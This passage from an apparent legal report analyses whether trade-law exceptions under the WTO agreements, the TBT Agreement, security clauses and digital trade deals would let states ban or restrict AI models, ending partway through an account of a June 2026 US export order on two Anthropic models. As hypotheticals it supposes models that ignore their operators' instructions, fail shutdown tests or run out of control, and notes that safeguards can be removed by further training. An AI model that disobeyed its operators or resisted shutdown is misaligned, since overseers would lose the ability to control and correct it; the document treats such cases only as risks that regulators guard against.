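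Shang and Du make a similar argument about sanctions on states that use AI for repression or espionage. They say that perhaps every major society is concerned about fundamental rights and national security, and that a state could use its constitution or parliamentary records to show that it regards this concern as a moral one. They conclude that public morals can justify both import and export restrictions.

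The argument's early premises are sound. IISD's *Environmental exceptions* notes that panels have repeatedly applied the life and health item to environmental measures, although the item never mentions the environment. The Appellate Body also read China's commitment on music to include downloads. If a commitment to open a market can expand in this way, it would be odd for the exceptions to it to stay as they were in the 1990s.

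The list of accepted concerns is weaker than it looks. Mishra also counts Chinese censorship among them, but the United States did not contest that the forbidden content could harm public morals in China, and the panel assumed that it could. Brazil and Colombia persuaded the tribunals that their aims were moral but failed to show that their measures were necessary.

Neither chapter deals with catastrophic misuse or loss of control, so a state would need new evidence that its society sees these as moral matters. Shang and Du quote the UN Secretary-General, who in 2019 called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", and a state could cite such statements to show that human control over machines is a moral concern. But a coding assistant that ignores an instruction is very different from a weapon that chooses its own targets, and the state would need evidence about such assistants.

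Critics say the broad reading makes a closed list meaningless. Serpin, in *The Public Morals Exception After the WTO Seal Products Dispute*, reports that some commentators think the seal ruling left the exception with no boundaries, so that states could disguise protectionism as morality. On that reading, the state that lost because it banned the kettle for wasting electricity could declare waste immoral and invoke the public morals exception.

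The critics can also invoke *effet utile*, a rule of treaty interpretation that requires tribunals to give some meaning to every term and every difference between terms. GATS lists public order beside public morals, and both treaties have a separate national security exception with its own conditions. If "public morals" includes national security, as Shang and Du propose, a state could avoid those conditions by calling its security interest a moral one. But the *WTO Seal Products Case*, a comment in the journal AJIL Unbound, calls the rule dangerous in WTO law because the drafters chose their words imprecisely.

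Defenders of a broad reading reply that the list is only the first test. The United States and the EU both had a genuine moral aim, yet both lost under the opening clause. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, counts twelve cases in which a defence failed there. This answers the worry about protectionism fairly well, but not the point about closed lists, because a list that admits any sincere concern and relies on later tests to reject measures is effectively an open category. Mishra asks whether panels should set any limits to public morals, but does not settle the question.

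The seal panel's test may itself limit the public morals exception. The state that banned the kettle would need laws, debates or surveys showing that its people regard wasted electricity as wrong, and few states could produce them. Most governments could easily prove that their societies condemn mass murder by disease, but few could yet prove a settled moral conviction about models that ignore their operators, because most of the public evidence concerns danger. For loss of control, the objection therefore has real force against a plea of public morals, but almost none against a plea of life or health, an interest the GATT has listed since 1947.

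### People outside the state's territory

The lists refer to human life and public morals but do not specify whose. This matters most for the export order, which may mainly protect people abroad.

In disputes over American bans on tuna from fleets that killed dolphins, two GATT panels disagreed about whether the life and health exception covers life outside the importing state's jurisdiction. In 1991 a panel held that it does not. In 1994 another panel held that a state could protect life outside its jurisdiction by regulating its own nationals and vessels, but it rejected a ban that could work only if other governments changed their policies. The GATT members adopted neither report, so neither is binding.

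The Appellate Body has since avoided the question twice. In *US–Shrimp*, it found a sufficient connection to the United States because the sea turtles migrated through American waters as well as others, and it did not decide what the limit might be. In *EC–Seal Products*, it recognised the question's importance but left it open because the parties had not argued it on appeal.

The dangers behind most restrictions on models would be at least as closely connected to the restricting state as the turtles were. An epidemic that starts abroad can reach the state within days, and a foreign attacker can launch a cyber-attack on it from anywhere. The state can therefore argue that it is protecting the lives of its own people, and treat the protection of others as a side effect. This argument weakens as the danger becomes more confined to other countries, for instance if the state fears that a foreign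 government will use the model against its neighbour's water supply.

The public morals exception offers a way around any territorial limit. The seal hunts that troubled people in the EU took place abroad. Shang and Du note that a state may restrict exports to spare its citizens the feeling of being "abetters" of a wrong committed elsewhere. On that view, the export order protects the consciences of the developer's fellow citizens, who do not want their country to supply the means of an attack. Opponents say this reasoning lets one state impose its values on another.

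An export order is less open to that criticism than an import ban, because the state restrains its own developer and need not ask anything of foreign governments. The criticism applies more strongly if the state exempts countries that adopt its preferred AI rules. The 1994 tuna panel would have objected to such pressure, but the Appellate Body in *US–Shrimp* was more accepting of such conditions.

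The tuna, turtle and seal disputes concerned measures to protect animals, and no complaining government represented those animals. If a state orders a block on exports of an AI model, the complainant might be Brazil, whose people the order is supposed to protect from cyber-attacks but also deprives of a model they could use for defence. None of these rulings decides whether a state may cite the safety of another country's population to justify a restriction when that country's government objects.

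## Open categories in WTO law and digital trade agreements

A state that fears loss of control has trouble finding a ground in GATT or GATS, because both lists of exceptions are closed. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT) has an open list. It covers technical regulations, which are mandatory rules on product characteristics. Under Article 2.2, such a rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a "legitimate objective". The article's examples are national security, preventing deception, and protecting human health or safety, animal or plant life or health, and the environment.

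The article introduces these examples with "inter alia" (among other things), so a state can also defend an objective that is not listed. The examples are also broader than the GATT grounds. They include human safety and the environment, so even the state that banned the wasteful kettle could argue that its ban protects the environment.

### How a panel judges an unlisted objective

*US–COOL* concerned an American law that required shops to label meat with its country of origin. Canada and Mexico said the real aim was to protect American livestock producers. The United States said the aim was to inform consumers, which Article 2.2 does not list. The panel considered whether this aim was genuine, justifiable and in line with public policies or social norms. It found that informing consumers about origin matched social norms in a considerable proportion of WTO members.

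On appeal in 2012, the WTO Appellate Body set out how a panel should proceed:

1. The panel identifies the objective from the rule's text, structure, history and operation. It may start from the state's own account but does not have to accept it.
2. If the objective is among the examples in Article 2.2, it is legitimate and the inquiry into legitimacy ends.
3. If not, the panel decides for itself. It can compare the objective with the listed examples and with aims that other WTO agreements recognise.
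4. The panel then considers whether the rule restricts trade more than necessary. The complaining state has to make the initial case that it does, whereas under the GATT exceptions the defending state has to justify itself.

WTO tribunals have accepted consumer information as a legitimate objective. *TBT協定をめぐる最近の判例の動向*, a review of three TBT disputes by Japan's agriculture ministry (MAFF), notes that the complainants proved discrimination in all three disputes but never a breach of Article 2.2. It infers that tribunals give states considerable room to pursue legitimate aims.

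A government that bans an open-weight model for ignoring its operator's instructions could first argue that the ban protects human safety. If the panel limited that ground to bodily injury, the government could defend human control of software as an unlisted objective. Because the panel may look at other WTO agreements, the government could point to public order, which is a ground in GATS but not in GATT. It could also cite the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the Chinese commerce ministry's statement that AI must stay under human control. Such evidence is much easier to find than proof of a settled moral conviction.

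The United States lost *US–COOL* because producers had to track far more information than ever reached shoppers, and the cheapest way to comply was to use only American animals. A state that tests AI models would risk a similar finding if it demanded extensive records from developers, used few of them in its safety decisions, and imposed higher costs on foreign developers than on local ones.

### The limits of the open list

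The TBT Agreement applies only to products, so it probably misses hosted access and may miss downloaded weights.

Even for goods, the measure has to be a technical regulation. In *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) writes that WTO tribunals require a mandatory measure that applies to an identifiable product and lays down its characteristics. A rule that every open-weight model must respond to a shutdown command would probably qualify, but a ban on one named model might not, because it prescribes no characteristics. Rules on production methods, such as how a developer trains or monitors its models, qualify only if the methods are sufficiently connected to the product's characteristics. Da Fonseca Azevedo leaves open whether the AI Act's requirements for a safe system have that connection.

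A legitimate objective under the TBT Agreement also does not excuse a breach of GATT. If weights are goods, a government that bans foreign open-weight models breaches the GATT rule against import restrictions and must justify the ban under GATT's closed list of exceptions. In *EC–Seal Products*, the EU objected that a rule could then have a legitimate aim under the TBT Agreement and still fail under GATT. The Appellate Body was not persuaded, partly because the EU had not named any aim that the TBT Agreement would accept but GATT would not. Preventing loss of control may be such an aim, at least where the feared harm is to property.

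A state can avoid the gap by applying the same rule to domestic and foreign models, as long as the rule does not put the foreign ones at a disadvantage. Such a rule does not breach GATT, so Article 2.2 becomes the main test. Under the agreement, members must also specify performance rather than design where appropriate. A rule that excludes models which fail a shutdown test is therefore easier to defend than one that excludes all models above a certain size.

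### AI rules before the TBT committee

WTO members must notify each other of draft technical regulations that could significantly affect trade, unless the drafts follow international standards. If an urgent safety, health or national security problem arises, a member can adopt the regulation first, but it must then notify the others immediately and explain the problem. Da Fonseca Azevedo estimates that members had notified around 500 measures on digital products by July 2024 and had raised formal concerns about 51 of them.

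The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021. The stated objectives included consumer protection and human health or safety, but also "quality requirements" and "harmonisation", which are not among the examples in Article 2.2. In March 2022 China objected that the definition of an AI system was too broad and asked the EU to remove the authorities' right to see source code. The EU replied that an authority would have to justify each request and would need the code to check that high-risk systems complied. China later questioned the conformity checks and the size of the penalties.

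These exchanges did not settle whether the AI Act is a technical regulation. Members have filed AI measures under codes for information technology or electrical machinery without deciding whether AI is a good. Da Fonseca Azevedo finds the committee's discussions superficial and notes that outsiders cannot see what members agree bilaterally. The WTO's director-general writes in the foreword to the organisation's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) that members are only slowly bringing AI into its deliberative bodies.

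International standards could give states more certainty. Under Article 2.5, a rule that pursues one of the listed objectives and accords with a relevant international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant can rebut this. A state that relies on an unlisted objective cannot use the presumption. The joint AI committee of two standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had published 31 standards by August 2024. Da Fonseca Azevedo describes the existing standards as largely guidelines that leave countries much discretion, so it is uncertain whether a national biosecurity or shutdown test could benefit from the presumption.

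### Licences and standards for services

GATS has no equivalent of Article 2.2 for hosted models. Article VI of GATS required members to negotiate rules that would keep licensing requirements and technical standards from becoming unnecessary barriers, but they have never agreed on a general necessity test.

A weaker rule applies in the meantime, and only in sectors where a member has made commitments. Licensing requirements and standards must not undermine those commitments through unclear criteria or burdens greater than necessary "to ensure the quality of the service". The complainant must also show that nobody could reasonably have expected such a requirement when the member made the commitment.

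A foreign developer's government could argue that no one in 1994 expected data processing to require a biosecurity licence. It could add that the licence has little to do with quality, since a model that explains how to grow a pathogen may still provide a high-quality service. The licensing state would reply that safety is part of quality. If that argument failed, it could invoke the GATS exception for protecting life and health.

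In 2021 a group of WTO members concluded a reference paper on domestic regulation, which they write into their own GATS schedules as additional commitments. The paper requires objective and transparent criteria, impartial procedures, reasonable fees and prompt decisions on applications. It contains no necessity test and no list of permitted aims, so a government that sets up an even-handed licensing system for hosted models does not have to justify its purpose under the paper. But the government would breach the paper if it demanded a licence and gave developers no adequate way to show that they qualify.

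### Public-policy clauses on data flows

Many newer trade agreements contain a separate promise to let data cross borders. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) requires its parties to allow electronic transfers of information across borders when a company covered by the agreement needs them for its business. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) has a similar rule. A state that blocks access to AI models hosted abroad stops prompts and answers from crossing the border, so it may breach such a promise even if it never opened the relevant service sector to foreign suppliers.

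Both agreements allow restrictions for a "legitimate public policy objective" but do not list the objectives. The restriction must not discriminate arbitrarily, disguise protectionism or go further than the objective requires. A 2024 protocol between the EU and Japan partly defines the phrase. It mentions public security, morals, life and health, public order and other fundamental interests of society, as well as the evolving nature of digital technologies. The hosted-model ban has an obvious public policy objective, and preventing loss of control would probably qualify too.

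The clause excuses only a breach of the data-flow commitment. If the same block also breaches the agreement's services chapter, the state needs one of the general exceptions, which in the CPTPP and USMCA are largely taken from GATS. Each treaty therefore contains the same mismatch that exists between the TBT Agreement and GATT.

Neither the United States nor China belongs to the CPTPP, so the largest developers could rely on its promises only through companies in member countries. American developers can benefit more directly from the USMCA, but only in Canada and Mexico.

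Da Fonseca Azevedo counts five trade agreements with provisions specifically on AI. Four of them are digital economy or partnership agreements that include Singapore. Most encourage cooperation on trustworthy AI frameworks. They do not give a government a new justification for excluding a foreign AI model.

### Can a state demand access to a model for safety tests?

Several digital trade agreements forbid governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of importing, selling or using the program. Negotiators wanted to stop states from extracting trade secrets from foreign companies. A safety authority inspecting an AI model may ask for the same material for a different reason.

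Source code is the instructions that programmers write, so a model's weights do not obviously count as source code. The USMCA also protects algorithms "expressed in" source code and defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps that solves a problem or obtains a result. A developer could argue that its model's weights are part of such a sequence, although the steps are in the software that runs the model.

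| What the authority asks for | Possible purpose | Effect of a source-code clause |
|---|---|---|
| Access through the API | To see whether the model helps with dangerous biology | None, because the authority sees no code |
| A version without safeguards, on the developer's servers | To measure the underlying capability | Probably none |
| The weights | To see whether further training removes the safeguards | Unsettled |
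| The code for training, filters or shutdown | To check how the safeguards work | The state needs an exception |

Authorities can therefore run many useful tests without access to protected material. The agreements differ on tests that do need it. The USMCA lets a regulator or court require source code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. This would cover an inquiry into a suspicious model, but a routine check of every new model may not count as "specific". Singapore's 2020 digital agreement with Australia has a similar exception.

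The EU's trade agreement with New Zealand is more permissive, allowing regulators and conformity assessment bodies to examine source code before or after a product enters the market to check that it complies with the law. The EU's 2025 digital trade agreement with Singapore takes a similar approach. Such a clause easily covers a mandatory test before release.

The CPTPP's source-code article has no express exception for regulators. It covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. A state that wanted the code of a popular chatbot would have to use the general exceptions, which again limit it to a closed list of grounds.

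If the model counts as a product, the TBT Agreement adds conditions on testing. The authority may request only the information it needs to assess conformity and set its fees, and it must protect confidential material. When the developer changes a model that has already passed, the authority may recheck only what is needed to restore adequate confidence that it conforms. For a frontier model, that could still mean a full retest, since a small amount of further training can remove a safeguard.

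### The Agreement on Electronic Commerce

A group of WTO members has also negotiated common rules on digital trade. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) states that 71 members circulated the agreed text in December 2024 and asked to add it to the WTO rulebook, which requires consensus. After two attempts failed in 2025, 67 members declared in March 2026 that they would apply the agreement among themselves on an interim basis. It will enter into force 30 days after the 45th acceptance. Members are aiming for mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026).

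The agreement's legal status is in dispute. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that India questioned the institutional basis of the interim arrangements at the WTO's General Council in July. The United States said the agreement was not a WTO agreement, while China and Singapore defended the arrangements. In late September the group's coordinators circulated written replies to India, but the agreement was still blocked from becoming part of the WTO rules.

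The text deals mainly with electronic contracts, paperless trade, consumer protection and similar matters. It also bans customs duties on electronic transmissions, so a party could not use a tariff to discourage downloads of foreign models. The ban matters more since the WTO-wide moratorium on such duties lapsed on 30 March 2026 (Mail & Guardian, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026). Da Fonseca Azevedo explains that the negotiators left out cross-border data flows and source code because consensus was too difficult to reach.

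The agreement incorporates the general and security exceptions from GATT and GATS, and adds exceptions for personal data, prudential regulation and indigenous peoples. It therefore relies on the closed lists rather than creating an open category for public policy.

The online publication Bot Populi argued that the security exception imported into an earlier draft is confined to nuclear materials, military supplies and wartime, whereas AI can also compromise critical infrastructure in peacetime. It also called the prudential exception too conditional and warned that a ban on demands for source code would weaken scrutiny of algorithms. The security exception also covers emergencies in international relations, which Bot Populi's description omits, but a dangerous model does not necessarily involve such an emergency.

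A state would rarely need the agreement's exceptions to ban a dangerous model, because such a ban would breach few, if any, of the main obligations in the final text. The negotiators dropped the source-code and data-flow rules that worried the critics. If a measure against biological misuse did breach the agreement, the state could still invoke the exception for protecting life and health. The criticism is stronger for measures against loss of control, and it would become more serious if the parties later used the agreement's review clause to add data-flow or source-code rules without an open public-policy exception.

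## National security exceptions in trade agreements

Most trade agreements have a separate exception for national security. A government restricting a foreign model would often prefer this exception to the general ones, because it leaves more to the government's own judgement and has no opening clause against arbitrary discrimination. In GATT and GATS, however, the security exception applies only in a few listed circumstances, and a dangerous model may not fit any of them.

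### The text

The national security exceptions in GATT Article XXI and GATS Article XIV *bis*, both reproduced in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), have the same structure. Paragraph (a) lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) lets it take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in three circumstances. Paragraph (c) lets it carry out its obligations under the United Nations Charter to maintain international peace and security.

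| Circumstance | GATT Article XXI (goods) | GATS Article XIV *bis* (services) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials, (b) | Action relating to fissionable materials or their source materials | The same, plus fusionable materials |
| Military supply, (b) | Action relating to traffic in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment | Action relating to services that directly or indirectly provision a military establishment |
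| War or emergency, (b) | Action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" | The same |
| UN Charter, (c) | Action in pursuance of Charter obligations on peace and security | The same |

Under GATS, a state that relies on paragraph (b) or (c) must also inform the WTO's services council as fully as possible when it takes a measure and when it ends one.

Lawyers disagree about how much the words "which it considers" let a state decide for itself. On the narrowest reading, the state decides only whether its action is necessary. A broader reading also lets it define its essential security interests, and the broadest lets it decide even whether one of the circumstances listed in the exception exists.

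### Russia's transit restrictions

No WTO panel had ruled on the national security exception until Ukraine brought a complaint against Russia. In 2016 Russia required road and rail freight from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to detour through Belarus, and banned the transit of some goods. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review the restrictions once Russia had invoked the exception, and did not defend them in detail.

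The panel disagreed, in the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). It accepted that the grammar of paragraph (b) allowed Russia's reading. But the three circumstances are there to limit the state's discretion, and they would be useless if each state could decide for itself whether they existed. The negotiating records from the 1940s pointed the same way. The drafters wanted to give states "some latitude" over their security interests and to prevent abuse by listing the circumstances. The panel therefore divided the work between itself and the state:

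1. The panel decides whether a listed circumstance exists. For an emergency, it also decides whether the state acted while the emergency lasted.
2. The state defines its essential security interests. It must do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they are genuine. They concern the basic functions of a state, namely protecting its territory and people from external threats and keeping law and order at home. A state that wants to protect its kettle makers cannot simply call them a security interest.
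3. The panel checks that the measure is a plausible way to protect those interests from the emergency.
4. The state alone decides whether the measure is necessary, so the panel does not look for milder alternatives.

The panel took "emergency in international relations" to mean armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they give rise to defence, military or public order interests. The further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more specifically the state has to explain what it is protecting.

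Russia explained very little. It described a "hypothetical" country with unrest just across its border, then pointed to a Ukrainian document that mentioned Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the UN General Assembly had already recognised that the situation involved armed conflict. Russia won, Ukraine did not appeal, and WTO members adopted the panel's report in April 2019.

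*Separating the Political from the Economic*, a 2021 study, argues that the third step, the panel's plausibility check, was circular and that the economic evidence called for a stricter assessment of Russia's restrictions. The check is easy to pass, but a state can still fail it, as Saudi Arabia did in 2020.

### Saudi Arabia and the United States

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster, beoutQ, then began showing sports programmes that belonged to the Qatari company beIN. Qatar complained that beIN could not hire Saudi lawyers to defend its rights and that the Saudi authorities did not prosecute the pirates. In 2020 a panel applied the same four steps to the security exception in TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property. That exception follows the GATT text.

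The panel found that an emergency existed. It accepted that keeping Saudi lawyers away from Qatari clients could be part of a policy of ending all contact between the two countries. It did not accept this justification for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the piracy, because a prosecution would not have required contact with Qataris and the piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries, such as European football leagues. Saudi Arabia appealed. After the two countries restored relations, Qatar told the WTO in April 2022 that it would not seek adoption of the report, as Weiler and colleagues note.

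In December 2022 WTO panels rejected American security defences in five disputes. Four concerned extra duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. The United States had submitted statements by the G7 and others about excess global steel capacity. In its report on China's complaint, the panel did not find that this excess capacity amounted to an emergency in international relations. The panels in the other three tariff disputes reached the same result, according to Third World Network.

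The fifth dispute was about an American rule that goods from Hong Kong must carry the label "China". The United States introduced the rule in 2020 in response to Beijing's security law for the territory. In 2022, a WTO panel held that the United States had not shown an emergency. The panel accepted that the United States and others were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong, but it found that the situation had not reached a "threshold of requisite gravity", as quoted in the South China Morning Post, by which it meant something close to a breakdown in relations between states or other participants in international relations.

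The United States appealed all five reports in January 2023, and no one has heard the appeals. Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China* quoted a US trade spokesman as saying the country would keep the label and would not "cede our judgment or decision-making over essential security matters to the WTO".

### The American position

The United States maintains that the national security exception is wholly self-judging, and that a panel can therefore only note that a state has invoked it.

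The United States' first argument is based on the text. The words "which it considers" introduce a single long phrase, and the United States thinks they govern all of it. In a submission to one of the WTO steel panels, it added that the phrase on emergencies describes when a state acts and does not define the state's security interests. Its second argument is about the role of WTO panels. In its opening statement to the panel on Hong Kong labels, it said a state's view of its security is "inherently political and subjective" and therefore beyond a panel's competence. It says it has held this position for more than seventy years.

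The third part answers the objection that other countries would have no remedy. In another submission to a WTO panel, the United States pointed to "non-violation" claims, in which a country seeks compensation for a lost benefit but does not ask for the measure to be declared unlawful. This remedy would be weak for AI services because, under GATS, the complainant must have lost a benefit it could reasonably have expected from a specific commitment. A state that restricts its own exports will rarely have made such a commitment, though a state that blocks hosted access may have.

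When WTO members adopted the panel report on Russia, the EU said that nothing in the WTO agreements supports the view that each state can judge for itself whether the security exception applies, and that unlimited discretion would invite abuse. Australia stressed that panels owe states deference, though not absolute deference. The panel had noted that international courts regularly decide legal questions with a political background.

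The panel's point about the list is the hardest for the United States to answer. It could say that states should apply the list honestly to themselves, but the drafters did not need such careful limits if they expected no one to check them. The United States' complaint that the panel argued on Russia's behalf is stronger.

### Applying the test to the three cases

Protecting people from a biological weapon is clearly an essential security interest, so the state behind the hosted-model ban would pass the second step. The export order would probably pass too, if the state fears attacks on power, water or communications. Peng's *Data Network as Critical Infrastructure* treats a cyber-attack on critical infrastructure as a matter of national security, far more serious than an ordinary crime. The state behind the open-weights ban would have to explain how a model that did not follow its instructions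 in a test threatens its territory, people or public order. None of these cases is close to armed conflict, so a panel would expect a specific explanation in each.

The states in all three cases would find it much harder to show that one of the listed circumstances applies. The nuclear item covers action "relating to" fissionable materials, and WTO tribunals read that phrase to require a close and genuine relationship between the measure and its aim. A state that blocks a model because the model explains how to enrich uranium might argue that this item applies, but the list has no equivalent item for biology.

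A state can rely on the exception for military supply if it stops its developer from serving a foreign army or a contractor that works for one, but an order that also cuts off foreign schools and hospitals goes well beyond military supply. If model weights are goods, the state could try to argue that the model is an "implement of war", because GATT's exception also covers traffic in arms. That would be difficult for a general-purpose model that most customers use to write emails and software.

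The remaining ground is an emergency in international relations. In 2020, India blocked dozens of Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat, two weeks after a deadly clash between the two countries' soldiers on their border. Shang and Du report that a Chinese embassy spokesperson said the ban abused the security exceptions. But India could have cited the clash, and a panel would probably have found an emergency regardless of its view of the apps. Australia had no similar event to cite when it excluded the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network, and the trade lawyer Tania Voon expected it to face significant difficulties if China complained.

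The exception therefore depends first on relations between the states, and only then on how dangerous the product is. A state could not use this item to block a dangerous model from a country it is on good terms with, but if it were in open conflict with that country, it could block even a fairly harmless model as long as the link to the emergency was plausible.

Some lawyers would set the threshold for an emergency lower. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, a 2019 blog post, says that the United States did face an emergency of "heightened tension or crisis", but admits that this might be a minority view. The 2022 panel rulings have made that view harder to defend. A state that cites general rivalry with China as its emergency would have to distinguish those rulings.

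### Private users and the model itself

In the standard cases, the feared harm comes from a criminal, a terrorist or the model itself. The panel in the Russian dispute gave some help to a state that fears such harm. It said that war includes fighting between a government and private armed groups, or between such groups. It defined international relations as political interaction "primarily" among sovereign states, which leaves a little room for other actors. It also included general instability that engulfs a state in its definition of an emergency, without specifying who must have caused it.

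If terrorists used a model to start an epidemic, or a model that nobody could shut down disrupted hospitals in several countries, the defending state could argue that this was general instability in the ordinary sense, since governments would close borders and blame one another. The state would not have to prove who was responsible, because the panel in the Russian dispute treated responsibility for the emergency as irrelevant.

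On a narrower reading, the words "international relations" must limit what counts as an "emergency". An epidemic or a power cut would qualify only if it seriously disturbed relations between states. This reading fits the wording better, and the panel in the Hong Kong dispute came close to it. A private attack might still qualify if another state sponsored the attackers or refused to stop them. Similarly, a runaway model might qualify if its home state refused to help shut it down.

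Timing is a separate obstacle, because a state has to act during an emergency to use the emergency exception. In the typical case for blocking an AI model, the harm has not happened yet, so a government trying to prevent a catastrophe acts too early to rely on that catastrophe. If it waits, it can use the exception, but the block may be too late to help. The general exceptions allow earlier action, since a state can protect life and health from a risk before anyone falls ill.

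A state that gets past this step should easily pass the plausibility check. Blocking hosted access is a plausible way to keep dangerous help from people in the country, even if some of them get around the block. But the Saudi ruling suggests that a panel might see no connection between the emergency and the measure if the state cites a crisis with one country but blocks models from everywhere, or if it blocks a model for business customers but leaves it open to the anonymous users it says it fears.

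Paragraph (a) of the security exception also allows a state to keep its test results secret. Russia cited this paragraph when it declined to explain itself further, and it succeeded because the emergency was public knowledge. A government whose only evidence is a classified test of a model could not count on the same result.

### The Charter route

Paragraph (c) does not require an emergency. A state that fears biological weapons could invoke it together with UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004. The resolution obliges states to prohibit non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control related materials, including through border and export controls.

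| Step in the argument | Standing |
|---|---|
| The resolution creates obligations under the Charter | Generally accepted: the Council acted under Chapter VII, and the Charter binds members to carry out its decisions |
| States must control technology that could be used to make biological weapons | In the resolution's text, for technology that meets its definition |
| A biologically capable model is technology of this kind | Argument |
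| A ban on the model is action "in pursuance of" the obligation | Argument; none of the rulings above dealt with paragraph (c) |

The third step depends on the definition of "related materials". The term means materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons, but only if they fall under relevant international treaties and arrangements or appear on national control lists.

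Exporting countries coordinate their controls on biology mainly through the Australia Group. Its lists include technology for making or using certain pathogens and equipment, but they were not written for general-purpose models. They also exempt information in the public domain, and a developer could claim that exemption for weights that anyone can download. The argument that the lists cover a model is stronger for a specialised model that designs pathogens than for a chatbot that knows a lot of biology.

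A state can instead put the model on its own control list. Read literally, the definition then covers the model if it could be used for such weapons. A complainant would object that a state cannot create its own international obligation by amending a domestic list and then use that obligation to excuse a trade restriction. The state would reply that the Council chose to refer to national lists because technology changes. Both arguments are reasonable, and a panel could accept either.

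Hosted access raises a further doubt because the customer receives answers, not the technology itself. The state would have a stronger argument if it relied on its duty to prohibit people from helping non-state actors obtain such weapons. But that duty concerns help given to would-be weapon makers, and a ban on the whole service would also stop everyone else from using it.

The fourth step is easier for exporting states than for importing ones. The resolution expressly calls for export controls and checks on end users, so a licence requirement for a biologically capable model resembles what the Council asked for. The resolution does not mention import bans, although an importing state could cite the general duty to establish domestic controls. Paragraph (c) also gives a state less freedom because it omits the words "which it considers", so a panel could decide for itself whether the obligation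 exists and whether the measure carries it out.

Neither the export order nor the open-weights ban can be justified this way. Resolution 1540 does not cover cyber-attacks or software that fails to follow its operator's instructions, unless either leads to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

### Newer clauses

Several later agreements have a different list or none at all. Article 32.2 of the USMCA allows a party to apply measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its own essential security interests, and doesn't limit this to listed circumstances. The CPTPP's clause is almost identical. A panel under either agreement could still ask whether the state acted in good faith, since that duty applies to all treaties. But the state would not have to show an emergency, so all three standard cases could fall within the clause if the government explained its fear sincerely and coherently.

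The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), whose fifteen members include China, Japan and Australia, has a longer list of security exceptions than GATT. It adds an exception for action to protect critical public infrastructure, including communications, power and water, whether publicly or privately owned. It also covers a "national emergency", which need not involve other states. The infrastructure exception fits an export order meant to guard against cyber-attacks. The emergency exception could apply to a model that is out of control inside the country, but only once the emergency has begun. The EU's agreement with Canada is closer to GATT, but its exception for military supply expressly covers technology, as well as supply to "other security" establishments.

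A national security exception excuses only a breach of the agreement that contains it. If Canada blocked a Mexican company's model, it could rely on the USMCA's broad exception in a USMCA dispute. Mexico could bring a WTO complaint about the same block, and Canada would then need the narrower exception in GATS.

### Bringing a complaint in 2026

Only governments can bring WTO complaints, so a developer has to persuade its own government to bring one. Even if that government wins, the panel's report takes effect only when WTO members adopt it, and they cannot do so while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* describes the latest refusals. A losing state can therefore keep a report from taking effect by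 appealing "into the void". The Mail & Guardian reported in September 2026 that states had done this 25 times, four of them in the past year.

Some members have agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which commits them to send appeals to arbitrators. The arbitrators' award binds the parties without a vote of the membership. The EU, China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom belong to the MPIA, but the United States does not.

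The value of a complaint thus depends on which WTO members are involved. If the EU challenged China's draft export licensing, the two sides could get a binding result. If Brazil challenged an American export order, such as the one of June 2026, it might win before a panel, but the United States could then appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is unable to hear cases. Brazil could not obtain the WTO's permission to retaliate while that appeal was pending. If the United States complained about a Brazilian ban and lost, it could also appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

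A favourable panel report may still help in negotiations, as the settlement between Qatar and Saudi Arabia suggests, though their wider reconciliation probably mattered more. Some governments have also prepared to act alone. Since 2021, EU law has allowed countermeasures when an opponent appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is unable to hear cases, and refuses interim arbitration.

Even a working WTO dispute system would be slow for AI models. Ukraine requested consultations in September 2016 and received the panel's final report in March 2019. WTO remedies normally apply only to the future, so a developer that waited as long would win access for a model it had probably already replaced.

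## Restrictions imposed by the exporting state

The closest real example of the export order is the US order of June 2026 against the developer Anthropic. It stopped foreigners from using two models that ran on the company's servers. The government based the order on export-control law, which it had mostly used for chips, machines and technical data. The order lasted 18 days, and no court or trade tribunal ruled on it.

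### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day in June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that they are the same underlying model. The general public could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse for cyber-attacks. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to a much smaller group.

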